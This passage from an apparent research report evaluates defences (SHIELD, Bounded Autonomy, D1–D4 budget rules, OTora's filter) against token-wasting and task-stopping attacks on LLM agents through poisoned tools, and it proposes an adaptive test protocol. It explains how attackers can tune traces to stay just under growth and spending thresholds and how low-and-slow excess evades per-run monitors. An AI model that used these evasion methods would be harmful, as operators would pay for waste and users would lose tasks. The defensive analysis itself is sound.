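SNES used the most resources but was the least successful method. A developer who tested an agent with SNES alone would have concluded that the agent opens the page about a third of the time, when a search using fewer resources gets it to do so more than half the time. A low success rate can reflect a poor search as easily as a good defence, even with a larger budget.

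An attacker who owns a tool may be able to search for an effective attack without paying for the model calls. Honest users start the sessions, and the attacker can see from each agent's behaviour whether it accepted the tool's last output. The victims then pay for the search as well as the attack, so the attacker's own spending is a poor guide to how long the search can last. However, each session gives the attacker only a little information.

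### An audit of four defences

The table covers the four defences with the most detailed results in the preceding sections. D1 to D4 are the rules on prompt size, growth, tool calls and spending that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Defence and test | What the attacker knew about the defence | Attack re-optimised with the defence running | How the test treated forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD, four earlier attacks | Nothing | Not in the main tests | Did not measure lost tasks; false alarms lower the F1 score |
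| Bounded Autonomy, three attacks | Nothing specific | No | As failed tasks |
| D1–D4, 41 recorded attacks | Nothing | No | As successes for the defence |
| D1–D4, seven constructed traces | Every threshold | No, because no agent ran | As successes for the defence |
| OTora's filter and monitor | The model, but apparently not the defence | None described | As successes for the defence |

None of these tests included a search for the best attack while the defence was running. OTora's third proposal, a reasoning budget, has not been tested.

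SHIELD adapts by storing attacks it has missed and improving the judge's instructions. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest that this helps it cope with adaptive attacks, but in their experiments the defence learns from attacks that stay the same. A real attacker could see which prompts SHIELD rejects and keep changing them until one passes. A test for forced stops would also check whether an attacker can get harmless text into the store of known attacks.

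Chen and colleagues report task success under attack, so forced stops count against Bounded Autonomy. For example, the defence lowered success from 57% to 43% under the strongest persistent-context attack. On their second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it also lowered success under the strongest persistent-context and induced-error attacks.

The persistent-context attack used the same text for every task, for both models, and for agents with and without the defence. The researchers varied only how often it appeared. An attacker who knew about the limit of three recovery attempts would aim every insertion at a subtask essential to the user. The results therefore do not show how far such an attacker could reduce task success.

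Li and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model, but that access doesn't include knowledge of the defence. An attacker who also knew how the filter scores relevance might get better results than those published.

### Recorded attacks cannot react

One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues recorded is designed to adapt by adjusting the size of its returns according to whether the agent keeps calling. It gives up some cost per call to last longer. In the 14 sessions with a known price, it cost a median of 8.3 cents, compared with $1.29 for the most direct attack. The adaptive attack did better on Llama 3.3 70B, where its average first-call ratio was about five times that of the direct attack, which never lasted more than two turns.

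These sessions evidently ran without the four rules, because one cost $1.37 and even the relaxed setting stops a run soon after 50 cents, so there was no limit to discover. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a recorded example against the moderate rules, the growth rule stopped it on the second turn, after 0.8 cents. That was the lowest leakage of their six attack types, but a recorded attack cannot adapt to the defence.

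### Seven traces built to fit the thresholds

To test attackers who know the rules, Zhang and colleagues wrote seven sequences of token counts and tool calls. They designed these traces around the moderate thresholds and calculated when the rules would stop each one. One trace grows quickly and serves as a control for the growth rule. The other six keep their growth below that rule's limits:

- One starts with a large first input and is meant to reach the limit on prompt size.
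- Four are meant to reach the limits on tool calls. They grow slowly, use several tools, make long chains of calls, or mix these approaches.
- One produces long outputs and is meant to reach the spending limit.

The rules stopped all seven. The highest leakage was 10.5 cents, from the trace with long outputs, whose last call crossed the ten-cent limit.

An attacker who knows the growth rule's limit of 10,000 added tokens per call can stay just under it. The trace with the large first input adds 9,999 tokens per call, and it had cost 10.3 cents when it exceeded the limit on prompt size on the third call. The spending limit would have blocked it at the same point. In the replays, the growth rule stopped examples of five of the six attack types after only 0.8 to 2.4 cents. Against an attacker who avoids that rule, the spending limit becomes the main protection.

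The recorded attack that spread its calls over several tools cost 12.8 cents under the same rules, even though it was designed without knowledge of them, so 10.5 cents is not the worst case. The traces were evidently designed to exercise each rule rather than to find the highest leakage.

The worst-case cost can be calculated from the rules. A run can have spent almost ten cents when it starts its last call. Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15, as in the earlier example, and the host caps output at 16,000 tokens and checks the 20,000-token input limit before sending. The last call can then add 6 cents of input and 24 cents of output, bringing the run's cost up to 40 cents, almost four times the highest leakage among the traces. The task ledger prevents this overshoot by reserving each call's maximum cost in advance.

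After testing the four slow traces aimed at the limits on tool calls, Zhang and colleagues replaced the limit on consecutive calls, which had stopped all 60 long workflows. They replayed the 41 recorded attacks against the new version, but the limits on prompt size or growth always acted first, so the replay did not test the new call limit. They report that the new limit passed seven boundary cases, but give no results for the four slow traces against it. The strongest evidence about informed attackers therefore applies to the old limit, which made the agent unusable for long tasks.

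### What offline traces leave untested

A trace is a list of token counts, and the test runs no model or tools. It shows that the rules would stop a run with those counts, but not that an attacker could make an agent produce them or that no other sequence would use more tokens.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with the large first input in five live sessions on each of two providers. On Mistral, growth reached 11,431 tokens, above the limit that the attack was supposed to stay under. The model's own output also adds to the history, so an attacker has less control over growth than the figure of 9,999 suggests. The rules stopped every session on the second turn, at an average cost of 0.45 cents per session.

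On Cerebras, growth peaked at 8,486 tokens, within its limit. The researchers had lowered the spending limit to 0.6 cents for this test, and the sessions cost an average of 0.82 cents, 37% over the limit. In the offline traces, 10.5 cents was only 5% over. The relative overshoot was larger in this test because a single call uses a larger share of a lower limit.

Other failures appear only in a working system, because testing with a trace means assuming that the counting is right. The host's token estimate may differ from the provider's count, a retry may reset a counter, or several agents may draw on the budget at once.

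Offline traces also leave out the user's task. If a rule stops a run after one cent of spending, the trace counts as a success for the defence, however close the agent was to finishing. But if the attacker wanted to interrupt the task, the attack has also succeeded.

### Small additions over many runs

A low-and-slow attack keeps the excess in each run below every threshold and relies on repetition. Suppose a company's agent uses 230,000 input tokens per run, as in the earlier example with 20 calls and 1,000-token returns. An attacker adds 30%, or 69,000 tokens, to each run. Over 10,000 runs, the company pays for an extra 690 million tokens.

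In each run, the attacker only has to lengthen each return by about 363 tokens, because the model rereads every return in all later calls. The input then grows by less than 1,400 tokens per return, and the moderate growth rule allows increases of up to 2,000. At $3 per million tokens, the excess costs $2,070 without caching, or about $390 if all repeated text comes from the cache at a tenth of the price.

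No single run looks unusual. If the standard deviation of normal runs is half the mean, or 115,000 tokens, the attack adds 0.6 standard deviations to each run. A monitor that stops runs at two standard deviations above the mean (460,000 tokens) would not stop the average attacked run, which uses 299,000. It would still stop some attacked runs, but mostly those that would have been long without the attack.

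A live experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why limits on each run cannot contain the cost of repeated attacks. Short attack sessions on Cerebras cost 0.32 cents each with or without the four rules, because the sessions without the rules had a two-turn limit and ended at the same point. At the rate measured with the rules on, repeated sessions would cost the victim $10 in about 24 hours.

The low-and-slow trace from Zhang and colleagues adds a little text at each turn of one long session, and the rules can catch it because its calls accumulate. It does not test an attack that starts again with every new session, where a per-run counter cannot add up calls across sessions.

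The host can detect such an attack by comparing averages over many runs. To make the excess three times as large as the standard error of the average, the operator needs about:

number of runs = (3 × coefficient of variation ÷ relative excess)²

The table uses the same average of 230,000 tokens and a coefficient of variation of 0.5. It assumes that the operator knows the normal average exactly and that the attack affects every run.

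| Excess per run | Runs needed | Extra tokens by then | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 1.7 million | $5 |
| 10% | 225 | 5.2 million | $16 |
| 5% | 900 | 10.4 million | $31 |
| 1% | 22,500 | 51.8 million | $155 |

The attack that would have wasted 690 million tokens becomes detectable after about 25 runs if someone compares the averages. An attacker who knows about this check can waste more tokens in total by wasting fewer per run, but this takes longer. At 100 runs a day, the 1% attack would take 225 days.

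Real systems are harder to monitor than the table suggests. A new model version or a change in customers' requests can shift the average by more than 1%. An operator who tests the average after every run will also see more false alarms than one who tests it once. The attack may also reach only some runs. If one run in ten uses the poisoned tool, a 30% excess raises the overall average by only 3%, and the operator needs 2,500 runs to notice. Recording spending by tool is useful because the operator can then compare runs that used each tool with runs that did not, which makes the excess easier to detect.

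### A test protocol

A test against adaptive attackers needs more decisions in advance than a test on recorded attacks. The operator should fix the defence's settings first and then do the following:

1. **State what the attacker knows.** One attacker should know every rule and threshold. Another should see only what a real outsider would see, such as whether the agent calls the tool again. If the second does much worse, the defence depends partly on secrecy.
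2. **Search separately for each goal.** The first search looks for the highest cost in runs that still give the right answer. The second looks for the most lost tasks.
3. **Keep the defence running during the search.** Every trial should go through the complete system, including retries, summaries and recovery. The tester should repeat the search when a setting changes, because an attack that fits one threshold may fit another badly.
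4. **Report the search budget.** This includes the number of trials, the tokens and the money, and the best result at several points along the way. If the attack was still improving when the budget ran out, the final figure understates what a more persistent attacker could do.
5. **Include benign hard tasks.** The agent should attempt them both with and without an attack, since they have the least room under any limit.
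6. **Plot cost against task success.** Each setting of the defence gives one point for each goal, based on the worst attack found for that setting.

Reusing an old attack is a poor substitute for the third step. Li and colleagues prepared an attack on LLaMA-3.1-70B and tried it unchanged on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where it worked in 21% of cases. Attacks prepared directly on GPT-3.5-Turbo worked in 48%. This experiment changed the model rather than adding a defence, but an attack prepared on an unprotected agent may similarly be less effective against a defended one.

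The search should also use more than one method. When Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks found by three language models, they had up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. Results for one type of task also may not hold for another. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally vulnerable over all 21 scenarios, at 8.3% and 11.1%. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus (95% interval 36% to 80%) and only 7% of the time on GPT-5.4 (1% to 30%). The intervals are wide but do not overlap.

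A complete test can be expensive. OTora's two searches on GPT-3.5-Turbo used about 27 million tokens for one task. Li and colleagues tested eight settings of their defences, so testing both goals at each setting would take 16 such pairs of searches, or about 430 million tokens. At the prices they list for that model, this would cost roughly $215 to $650, depending on the share of output tokens. Fifty tasks would cost 50 times as much. A developer could run full searches on a few tasks and reuse the attacks on the rest, but should report results for the two groups separately. The test account also needs a hard spending cap.

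### Reading the curve

A flat cap on a whole task shows why both goals belong on the curve. Suppose an ordinary task needs 230,000 tokens and a hard one 900,000. The slack is the cap minus what the task needs:

| Cap on the task | Slack for an ordinary task | Slack for a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tokens | 70,000 | None, the agent cannot finish |
| 500,000 tokens | 270,000 | None, the agent cannot finish |
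| 1,000,000 tokens | 770,000 | 100,000 |

The slack is the most an attacker can waste before the task fails. Raising the cap therefore makes it harder for an attacker to force a stop, but lets them hide more waste in a task that succeeds. At the highest cap, an attacker can make an ordinary task use more than four times the tokens it needs, and can stop a hard task by adding only a little over 100,000.

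In a run of 20 calls, an attacker could use up 70,000 tokens of slack by adding about 3,700 tokens to the first tool return, because the model rereads that return in each of the 19 later calls.

One defence is clearly better than another if it keeps cost lower at every level of task success, for both goals. If their curves of cost against task success cross, the choice depends on whether the operator would rather pay for excess usage or lose tasks. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring such a curve when they varied the threshold of OTora's filter and reported the effect on benign accuracy. A full curve would also require a new search for attacks at each threshold, and the share of attacked tasks completed there.

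### Bounds and detection rates

Some claims about a defence hold for every attacker, including those nobody has thought of. Others describe only the attacks in the test.

| Claim | Which attackers it covers | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A task never uses more than its token cap | Any attacker | A model call that bypasses the gateway, or a quote that is too low |
| A run costs at most its spending limit plus one call | Any attacker | Parallel calls, or a retry that resets the total |
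| D1 to D4 stop all 41 recorded attacks | The attackers in those recordings | An attack that stays below the thresholds |
| SHIELD has an F1 score of at least 95% | Attackers who use the four tested types | A new type of attack, or a reworded one |
| OTora's filter at 0.7 lets 48% of attacks through | An attacker who ignores the filter | A search with the filter running |

The two kinds of claim need different tests. To test a bound, testers should attack its assumptions, for example by running many agents at once, cutting the connection during a call or sending text whose token count the host estimates badly. A single run over the cap disproves the claim. Even if the bound holds, the cap may be too high to be useful, since a limit of ten million tokens does not protect a user whose tasks need 230,000.

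An ordinary confidence interval for a detection rate can mislead. When a defence has stopped 41 of 41 attacks, the rule of three puts the share of missed attacks below about 7%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. An adaptive attacker chooses the attack most likely to be missed and can then use it every time.

The bounds in the table also cover only one of the attacker's goals. They limit the resources the victim uses, but none guarantees that the task will finish. Chen and colleagues prove that their ledger never exceeds its cap, but they describe recovery as best-effort. Testers can still only measure task success under attack, and only against the attackers they have tried.
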